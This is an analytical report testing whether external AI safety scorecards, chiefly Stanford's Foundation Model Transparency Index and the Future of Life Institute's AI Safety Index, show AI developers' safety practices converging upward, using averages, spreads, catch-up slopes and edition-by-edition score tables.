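# External safety scorecards as a test of whether AI developers' practices are converging upward

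## What upward convergence would look like in a scorecard

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison in which an outside body grades several AI developers on stated safety criteria, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release or protects employees who report problems. Researchers at Stanford University published an early one, on transparency, in October 2023, and nonprofits and individuals have since added others. Some of these bodies have now graded much the same companies several times, so their scores can help test the claim, held by some people in the industry, that careful developers who stay at the front of the field raise everyone else's safety standards.

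### The race-to-the-top claim

Supporters usually call upward convergence a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners because they expect their rivals to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did most to popularise the idea. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of seven company values. The company says there that it wants to "constantly set the industry bar for AI safety and security" and get other developers to follow.

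When Anthropic (2026) issued the third version of its safety policy, it reviewed what the first version, from 2023, had achieved. The company had hoped to encourage competitors to write similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. It considered this a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. It had also hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. By its account, this went less well because tests of the models turned out to be too ambiguous to support the case for joint action.

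One developer's caution could spread to others in several ways. Customers might prefer safer products and leave developers that lag behind. Once one company commits to a measure, others also find it harder to call it impractical or premature, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. And legislators can write a leader's practice into law. These routes should look different in the scores, because a law takes effect on one date for every company it covers, including those that feel no pressure from customers, whereas companies that imitate a leader should change one at a time.

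Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition fixes some faults, because customers complain when a model is unreliable. But he has doubts about the companies that lag behind. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025) points out that Meta published its safety policy 17 months after Anthropic, and he calls the supposed race "not a very fast one". He argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely, so he wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for all frontier developers. He adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has not claimed that the race would be enough by itself.

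The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because average standards could rise for years while the slowest companies barely improve. Each side could then cite the same scores as evidence, so any test has to examine how the gains are distributed across companies.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and scorecards

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) singles out such models because they could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Deciding which companies qualify takes judgement, and each scorecard's publisher decides differently. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, started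 from a public leaderboard of model quality. It then considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. It also kept the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the cut-off date.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The core of a framework is usually an if-then rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes one from Anthropic's policy at the time. The rule required Anthropic to upgrade its protections if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use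 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model until the required safeguards exist.

A company may not follow its published safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who rate frameworks for the French nonprofit SaferAI, cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document despite having committed to share test results. They also acknowledge that a company with good internal practices but little documentation will score too low. Interpreting a rise in such ratings as a rise in safety therefore assumes that documentation and practice change together.

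Scorecards differ in how much they lean on promises, disclosures or measured behaviour, and in how often they appear.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford-led researchers) | What developers disclose about their models | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices in six areas | December 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 |
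| SaferAI ratings | Safety frameworks, against risk-management criteria | October 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims (Zach Stein-Perlman) | Companies' work to avert catastrophic risks | Running updates, the latest in September 2025 |
| University of California, Berkeley assessment | Risk management | April 2026 |
| Agent-behaviour tracker | How models act when they work autonomously | Reported December 2026 |

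The last two entries offer little on trends so far. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions the Berkeley assessment alongside the better-known index. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) doing worst. This finding covers a single moment, so it can't show whether companies are drawing together or moving apart.

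### Three measures and five patterns

Write $s_{i,t}$ for the score of company $i$ in edition $t$, and $n$ for the number of companies. The average in edition $t$ is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{i,t}$$

The spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a company's score and the average:

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{i,t}-m_t\right)^2}$$

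Catch-up needs two editions. Let $g_i = s_{i,2}-s_{i,1}$ be the gain of company $i$ and $\bar g$ the average gain. Then plot each company's gain against its starting score and fit the best straight line. Its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_{i}\left(s_{i,1}-m_1\right)\left(g_i-\bar g\right)}{\sum_{i}\left(s_{i,1}-m_1\right)^2}$$

A slope of −0.2 means that a company that started ten points higher gained two points less on the fitted line. A negative slope therefore means that the companies that started behind were catching up, and a positive slope means that the companies already ahead gained most.

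Upward convergence means that the average score rises while the spread of scores shrinks. It is one of five broad patterns that could appear between two editions of a scorecard.

| What the companies do | Average | Spread | Catch-up slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rise and draw together (upward convergence) | Rises | Shrinks | Negative |
| All rise but drift apart | Rises | Grows | Usually positive |
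| A leading group pulls away and the rest stand still | Rises | Grows | Positive |
| Nothing moves | Flat | Flat | Near zero |
| All fall together | Falls | Flat if the falls are equal, smaller if the leaders fall furthest | Zero or negative |

The second and third rows look alike on all three measures and differ only in the individual gains. That difference is what matters for Adler's worry about the floor, because the weakest companies are improving in only one of the two cases.

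Upward convergence would be complete if every company reached what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found at any rated company on every criterion. The spread in scores would then be zero. Even the leaders would have to improve, because no company has the best provision on everything. Companies would copy from one another, with the front-runner adopting some provisions from middling companies.

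All three measures also depend on following the same companies through every edition, which matters because the number of rated companies keeps growing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies in its December edition, up from six in the first and seven in the second, and the institute rated nine in July 2026.

### A worked example

Take four imaginary companies and a scale from 0 to 100.

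| Company | First edition | Second edition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Spread | 15.8 | 23.1 | |

Every company improved and the average rose by ten points, but the spread also grew, and the gap between A and D widened from 40 points to 58. In the first edition, the distances from the average are 20, 10, −10 and −20. Their squares add up to 1,000, a quarter of that is 250, and the square root is 15.8. The same steps give 23.1 for the second edition. The slope is calculated by multiplying each company's starting distance from the average by the distance of its gain from the average gain. The products are 200, 40, 60 and 160, which add up to 460, and dividing by 1,000 gives a slope of +0.46. Each extra point at the start therefore went with almost half a point of extra gain.

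Now suppose the second edition's scores had been 62, 56, 44 and 38 instead. The average is again 50, so "safety scores up ten points" would be an accurate headline for either outcome, but this time the spread falls to 9.5 and the slope is −0.40. Higher scores and convergence between companies are separate findings that each need their own evidence.

Adding a company to a scorecard can obscure changes in both the average and the spread. If a fifth company, E, joins the second edition in the table with a score of 10, the average drops from 50 to 42 and most of the improvement seems to disappear, while the spread rises to 26.1, even though A, B, C and D have done nothing different.

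The slope and the spread can also disagree with each other. Economists who ask whether poor countries catch up with rich ones have long used both measures for this reason. A standard result about fitted lines connects them:

$$\sigma_2^2 = (1+b)^2\,\sigma_1^2 + v$$

Here $v$ is the variance the fitted line leaves unexplained, such as when one low scorer rises sharply while another doesn't move. The spread can shrink only if $b$ lies between −2 and 0, so some catch-up is necessary, but a large $v$ can cancel its effect. In an extreme case, the four companies reverse their ranking and gain ten points on average: A goes from 60 to 30, B from 50 to 40, C from 30 to 60 and D from 20 to 70. The slope is then −2, which looks like very strong catch-up, but the spread is unchanged.

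### Convergence downward

The slope and the spread don't show whether companies are converging at a high level or a low one. If A falls from 60 to 40, B from 50 to 36 and C from 30 to 28, while D stays at 20, the spread falls from 15.8 to 7.7. The slope is −0.52, a stronger "catch-up" than in the upward version of the example. Of the three measures, only the average shows the decline, dropping from 40 to 31.

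Scores are more likely to converge downward when the scale has a hard bottom. The Future of Life Institute counts an F as zero, so a company with straight Fs cannot score any lower. If standards slipped at every company, only scores above zero could fall, and the gap between companies would shrink.

Rivals might copy a leading company's good practices, but they could also copy its retreats. When Anthropic loosened parts of its framework in 2026, the research centre GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also hoped they would copy the new reporting that came with it. Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness in companies' frameworks, several of which measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If enough companies do this, each one's lapse can lower the standard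 for the next. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the institute's reviewers had found four leading developers weakening or dropping earlier pause commitments.

### Catch-up by chance

Low scores tend to rise in the next edition and high scores tend to fall, even when no company changes anything. This is regression to the mean. A score depends partly on what the company does and partly on luck, such as a strict reviewer, an ambiguous sentence in a policy, or a document the researchers missed. The companies at the bottom of any edition are there partly because of bad luck, which usually does not repeat in full.

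The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose each score is a fixed true value plus fresh noise in every edition, with variance $\sigma_q^2$ for the true values and $\sigma_e^2$ for the noise. A company's gain is then just its second helping of noise minus its first. The first helping is also part of the starting score, with the opposite sign, so the expected slope is

$$b = -\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

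This is the negative of the share of the first edition's variance that comes from noise. In the worked example, the first edition has a variance of 250. If noise typically moved a score by 5 points, the noise variance would be 25 and the expected slope would be −0.10. Company D, which starts 20 points below the average, would be expected to gain 2 points from noise alone, and Company A would be expected to lose 2. If noise typically moved scores by 8 points, the slope would be about −0.26, which a reader could easily mistake for a real trend.

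The noise in the actual scorecards is hard to estimate. Stelling and colleagues write that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, and moving from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" on their scale adds 25 points on that criterion. With 65 criteria, many such disagreements would cancel out. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute give letter grades to whole areas of practice and decide for themselves how to weigh each piece of evidence, which leaves more room for personal judgement. Disagreement between graders would be the natural way to estimate the noise, but outsiders cannot see it because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained.

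One partial defence is to check the spread of the scores as well as the slope. In the simple model the variance of the scores is $\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2$ in both editions, so luck alone produces a negative slope but no lasting reduction in spread. This check fails if the noise variance changes, for example because a larger panel averages out more of its members' quirks. That would be an instrument change, meaning a change in a scorecard's criteria, graders or evidence that moves scores when conduct has stayed the same.

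The other defence is to sort companies by their scores in the first of three editions, then measure their gains from the second to the third. The luck that put a company at the bottom of the first edition doesn't affect its later gain, so if practices haven't changed, the expected slope of gains against first-edition scores is zero. The institute's index has enough editions for this. SaferAI has run enough rounds too, but its first covered all of a company's public documents and its later method covers only the framework, so the starting scores and the later gains would not measure the same thing.

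## The 2023 baseline and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI published their first scorecards only in late 2024, so evidence of where companies stood in 2023 has to come from elsewhere. Two comparisons date from autumn 2023. One is a quick grading of the answers that companies gave the British government about their safety policies. The other is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which its researchers have since repeated twice.

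### The answers to the UK government

The UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, the government asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to outline their safety policies, and it published their answers on 27 October. The request, set out in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), covered nine areas:

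- managing risk as models become more capable
- testing models for dangerous behaviour
- sharing information with governments and users
- security, including protection of the model files
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities
- labelling AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- monitoring for misuse
- checks on training data

Alongside the answers, the government published a list of 42 good practices, which it called an early contribution that would need regular updating. Within weeks of the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues turned the list into a marking scheme. Their review, which appears on the website of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, used 15 scorers with backgrounds in AI research, regulation and forecasting. The scorers gave two points for each practice an answer met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it did not.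 At least two people checked each score, and the researchers converted the total out of 84 to a percentage.

Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. The reviewers did not score Inflection. The six scores averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Part of Anthropic's lead came from being the only company that had published a safety framework by then. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's.

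These scores rate the companies' written answers, which are a rough guide to what the companies do. Amazon's answer was short, and Anthropic lost points on training data because it seems to have thought the question concerned only user data. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so the reviewers suspected the wording was too loose. No company had invited outsiders to assess its training data. The reviewers hoped the comparison would encourage a "race to the top", but a single review can't show whether that happened.

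### How the Stanford researchers score transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) graded ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It assessed each developer's flagship model against 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency and gave the developer one point for each indicator it satisfied. Thirty-two indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 35 concern its distribution and use.

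Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any disagreement by discussion. The company can then contest the result, as eight of the ten did in 2023. The researchers publish their disagreements, so readers can estimate how much noise the grading adds. In 2023 they disagreed on 148 of 1,000 decisions, or about 15 per company. If a coin toss had settled each one, a company's total would typically have moved by about two points ($\sqrt{14.8 \times 0.25} \approx 1.9$), which is small compared with that year's range of scores, from 12 to 54.

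Missed documents are a more serious source of error. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched by hand for information on six companies and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Some low scores in 2023 probably reflect similar gaps, although companies had a chance to point them out.

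The first edition also shows that 82 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, while the average company satisfied 37. The average company could therefore have made most of its possible improvement by doing what at least one competitor already did.

### Scores in three editions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the second edition, which came out in May 2024. The third followed in December 2025.

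| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

By these averages, transparency rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. But the list of companies changed with each edition. Only six companies appear in every edition, and they form the fixed group for this index.

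| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Spread | 14.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the six companies' scores fit the pattern of upward convergence. The average rose by 18 points, the spread shrank, and the catch-up slope was −0.91, so a company's lead in 2023 had almost disappeared a year later. All six scores then fell, and the average dropped by 11 points while the spread barely changed.

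Over the whole period, the average rose by seven points and the spread fell by almost three, which is still modest upward convergence. The slope over the two years is −1.40, and a value below −1 means that the order tended to reverse. Meta fell from first of the six to last and OpenAI from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first.

Comparing the 2023 scores with the changes from 2024 to 2025 guards against regression to the mean. The slope is −0.49, meaning that companies with lower scores in 2023 tended to lose less when scores later fell. Meta accounts for much of this slope, which shrinks to −0.23 without it.

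The lasting rise in the average also depends on one company, AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that sells mainly to businesses. The other five are large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their average went from 38.0 to 49.6 and back to 38.4, while their spread fell from 14.4 to 6.2 and then 5.1. They converged on roughly their starting average, as Amazon and Anthropic moved up and Meta and OpenAI moved down. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The scores fit that explanation better than they fit a race to the top.

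The result is different again for the nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions: the six above plus IBM, Mistral and Writer. Their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, and their spread more than doubled, from 9.5 to 22.6. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it, and less on industry-wide pressures. If other companies were following the leader's example, some should have scored close to IBM's record, but IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied.

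### How far the method moved the scores

For the 2024 edition, the researchers kept all 100 indicators and the standard for earning a point, but they asked companies to report the information instead of searching for it themselves. Of the 19 companies they asked, 14 submitted reports. A company could include facts it had never published, because the report would make them public. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without this information the average would have been about 44, so the new procedure accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Changes in the list of companies explain very little of it, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average.

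It is debatable whether this counts as an instrument change. The index measures disclosure, and a company that reveals its carbon emissions for the first time really has become more transparent. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for a model the researchers had already graded in 2023, and it released the first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for that model during the process. But the researchers' questionnaire prompted these disclosures, so they are poor evidence that companies were following one another.

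Some points were also easy to earn. The average score on data labour, the human work of producing and labelling training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no data labour from outside their own organisation. The average among the other 11 was 36%. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

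The 2025 edition changed far more. It kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. Many indicators became stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

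According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports the year before to 30%. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies from public sources, and those companies averaged 25 points, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in openness, because on six indicators that depend only on public material, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the rest 3.5. In the fixed group, only Anthropic switched from writing its own report to having the researchers compile one, so its five-point fall is especially hard to interpret.

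Changes in which companies were scored explain most of the 17-point fall in the overall average. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only six points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63. Stricter indicators could account for all of the remaining six points, but the totals alone can't show whether they do, because 91 of the 100 indicators were new or altered.

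The researchers themselves are more confident that transparency declined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) states that conclusion in its title, though it tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind. The researchers' best evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but no longer does, AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The researchers also count the drop in participation as a step backwards.

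These examples show that some companies withdrew information, but not how large the overall decline was. The companies' results also differ too much to be explained only by a change in questions that applied to all of them. Mistral lost every point it had held on training resources, and its flagship changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. IBM improved in all three parts of the index. Its effort in filling in the forms probably helped, since nearly all of its answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers.

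Another edition with the same indicators would make the trend much clearer, but Stanford CRFM had not published one by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues had expected the next edition to show an effect from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Act would be a common shock, affecting developers at the same time, but the index can't yet show whether it raised scores.

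### Disclosure and safe conduct

Bommasani and colleagues write in the 2024 edition that "transparency does not equate to responsibility". A company earns the point for risk evaluation by testing its model before release and publishing the results at release, so alarming results would earn the same point as reassuring ones. Since 2024, participating companies have also chosen which model counts as their flagship, and the researchers acknowledge that a company might choose its most transparent one.

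Much of the total score has little to do with safety. In 2025, 34 of the 100 indicators concerned training data, computing power and other resources. IBM satisfied all 34, while OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three. IBM scored 95 points overall and OpenAI 35, but both satisfied four of the five indicators about measures to make the model safer. Anthropic also satisfied four, while Meta and xAI satisfied none. A ranking based on precautions against dangerous models would therefore be quite different from the index's.

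The two 2023 comparisons reward opposite choices about whether to let the public download a model. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit for doing so, and Meta, which did, ranked first. The Cambridge reviewers ranked Meta last, partly because it lost points on securing model files and preventing misuse, both of which are harder once anyone can have a copy.

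## The FLI AI Safety Index: results of four editions

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives much more weight to precautions against dangerous models than Stanford's transparency index does. It has graded six companies in all four of its editions, from December 2024 to July 2026. The grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose over that period. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai did not improve as a group, so the gap between them and the leaders widened.

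### How the institute makes a grade

The index has six domains:

- risk assessment: how thoroughly a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the results
- current harms: results on safety benchmarks, safeguards against misuse, privacy and, since July 2026, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks: the quality of the company's published framework
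- existential safety: plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability: the company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who raise concerns
- information sharing: what the company discloses about its models and incidents, and its public stance on risk and regulation

The institute's staff collect evidence on a list of indicators in each domain, with 37 indicators across all domains in July 2026. They draw on technical documents, company policies, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a survey about practices it may not have disclosed. They then compile the evidence into one grading sheet per domain. They cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves, so they assume that official statements are true.

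A panel of six to eight academics and policy specialists grades the companies. Each reviewer covers the domains that match their expertise and gives every company a letter from A+ to F in each one. The grading sheets define the letters by absolute standards, so a reviewer can fail every company. Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator. In July 2025, one told the Future of Life Institute that they had put more weight on how companies treat and govern risks, arguing that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot".

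The institute converts the letters to numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\bar g_{i,d}$$

Here $\bar g_{i,d}$ is the average grade of company $i$ in domain $d$. In July 2025, Anthropic's domain scores, in the order listed above, were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. Their average is 15.85/6 = 2.64.

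Finally, the institute turns the score back into a letter. The published grades all fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Small changes near a boundary can therefore look important. OpenAI slipped from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and because a C+ begins at 2.3, this tiny fall cost it a grade. (One sentence of the July 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's table and the institute's website have a C.)

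Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. Going from a D to a C in one domain therefore adds only 0.17 points to a company's overall score.

### The overall scores

The first column of scores comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
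|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
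| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |

In early December 2026, the July edition was still the latest on the website of the Future of Life Institute.

The average score of the original six companies rose between the first edition and the fourth, in July 2026. The average of all graded companies barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.27, because the three companies added after the first edition averaged 0.56.

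### The six companies in every edition

The fixed group is the six original companies. The leaders in the table are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which took the top three places in every edition.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Spread | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Average of the three leaders | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
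| Average of the other three | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Gap between leaders and others | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

The average score rose by 0.38 points from the first edition to the last, but the spread grew by almost half and the catch-up slope is +0.23. These scores therefore do not show upward convergence.

All of the extra spread comes from the gap between the leaders and the rest. With two groups of equal size, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

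$$\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{G}{2}\right)^2 + W$$

$G$ is the gap between the two group averages, and $W$ is the average variance within the groups. The part of the variance due to the gap grew from 0.172 in December 2024 to 0.467 in July 2026, while the part within the groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.074.

In December 2024 there was no obvious dividing line among the six scores, and Z.ai in fourth place was 0.21 points behind OpenAI in third. A year later, the gap between third and fourth was 0.91 points. According to The American Bazaar, Sabina Nong of the institute told reporters that she saw "two clusters of companies".

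All three leaders' scores rose, OpenAI's by 0.96 points, Anthropic's by 0.53 and Google DeepMind's by 0.46. OpenAI's gap to Anthropic shrank by more than half, from 0.81 points to 0.38. People who believe in a race to the top would expect this of a close rival, but Google DeepMind ended slightly further behind Anthropic than it began. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since July 2025, and all three leaders' scores fell slightly in the latest edition.

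Meta had the lowest first score but gained 0.67 points, more than Anthropic did. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework, more testing and a more serious attitude to advanced AI after a change of leadership. xAI gained almost half a point but had lost it by July 2026. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests and criticised the reported use of its Grok model to produce sexual abuse images of children. Z.ai lost half a point, regained it and then fell again, finishing 0.23 points below its first score.

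Of the five patterns a scorecard could show, these scores are closest to a leading group pulling away while the rest stand still, with Meta as the exception. They therefore fit Adler's concern about the companies at the bottom better than the hope that leaders pull everyone up. The lowest score in the fixed group was 0.65 in both December 2024 and July 2026, though Meta was last in the first edition and xAI in the latter.

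### The institute's account of the gap

The index's first edition reported "large risk management disparities", with some companies making serious efforts to assess risks and others not taking "even the most basic precautions". In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute said the gap was widening because a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. It blamed the lack of a common regulatory minimum. In the fixed group, the gap between leaders and others did grow between those two editions, by 0.37 points.

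The December 2025 message fits the scores less well. Cumming (2025) announced in the headline of the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that the top performers "Widen the Gap". In the fixed group, the gap barely widened, from 1.20 to 1.22. If we add DeepSeek, which the institute also graded in both 2025 editions, the spread among the seven companies fell from 0.75 to 0.64, while their average rose from 1.40 to 1.64. These scores fit upward convergence because DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Z.ai gained 0.50.

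The Future of Life Institute's full report for that edition was more mixed than the headline. It described both "widening disparities" between the upper and lower tiers and "an emerging alignment around baseline norms". It suggested that recent steps by some lower-tier companies, such as Meta's framework, could help close the gap in the next edition. Meta did improve, but the other four lower-tier companies' scores fell. The tier's average dropped from 1.08 to 0.84, while the leaders lost only 0.04. DeepSeek lost most of its earlier gain, so the convergence of late 2025 lasted for one edition.

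The institute had earlier written of baseline norms, but its July 2026 conclusion warned of a "collective race to the bottom", mainly because leading companies had weakened their pause commitments. The leaders' overall scores barely fell, so the warning rests on what reviewers wrote about particular promises.

### Where the leaders gained

The next table gives each company's grades in the order of the four editions.

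| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+, C+, B, C+ | C, C, B, C+ | C, C-, C+, C+ | D+, D, D, D+ | F, F, D, D- | D+, F, D+, F |
| Current harms | B-, B-, C+, B- | D+, B, C-, C | C+, C+, C, C | D, D+, D+, D- | D, D+, F, F | D+, D, D, C- |
| Safety frameworks | D+, C, C+, B- | D-, C, C+, C+ | D-, D+, C+, C | F, D+, D+, C- | F, D+, D+, D | F, F, D-, D- |
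| Existential safety | D+, D, D, D+ | D-, F, D, D+ | D, D-, D, D | F, F, F, F | F, F, F, F | F, F, F, F |
| Governance and accountability | C+, A-, B-, B | D+, C-, C+, C | D+, D, C-, C- | D-, D-, D, D+ | F, C-, D, F | D, D+, D, F |
| Information sharing | D+, A-, A-, B+ | D-, B, B, B- | D, B, C, B- | F, D, D-, D+ | C, C+, C, D | C, D, C-, D |

Converting these letters back to numbers and averaging them shows where each group gained or lost. These averages are slightly too low because the institute rounds grades down.

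| Domain | Leaders, December 2024 | Leaders, July 2026 | Others, December 2024 | Others, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Existential safety | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Information sharing | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

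About three-quarters of the leaders' improvement came from information sharing and safety frameworks, which mostly concern what companies publish. In the two domains closest to actual conduct, risk assessment and current harms, the leaders' scores hardly changed and the other companies' scores fell. The leaders' rise is therefore weaker evidence of safer practice, although publishing a framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to.

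Grades for information sharing changed most. In December 2024, xAI and Z.ai each had a C in this domain, ahead of all three leaders. By the next edition, seven months later, Anthropic had risen from a D+ to an A-, OpenAI from a D- to a B, and Google DeepMind from a D to a B. Changes to the index may explain part of this rise, because the institute renamed the domain and revised its indicators between editions.

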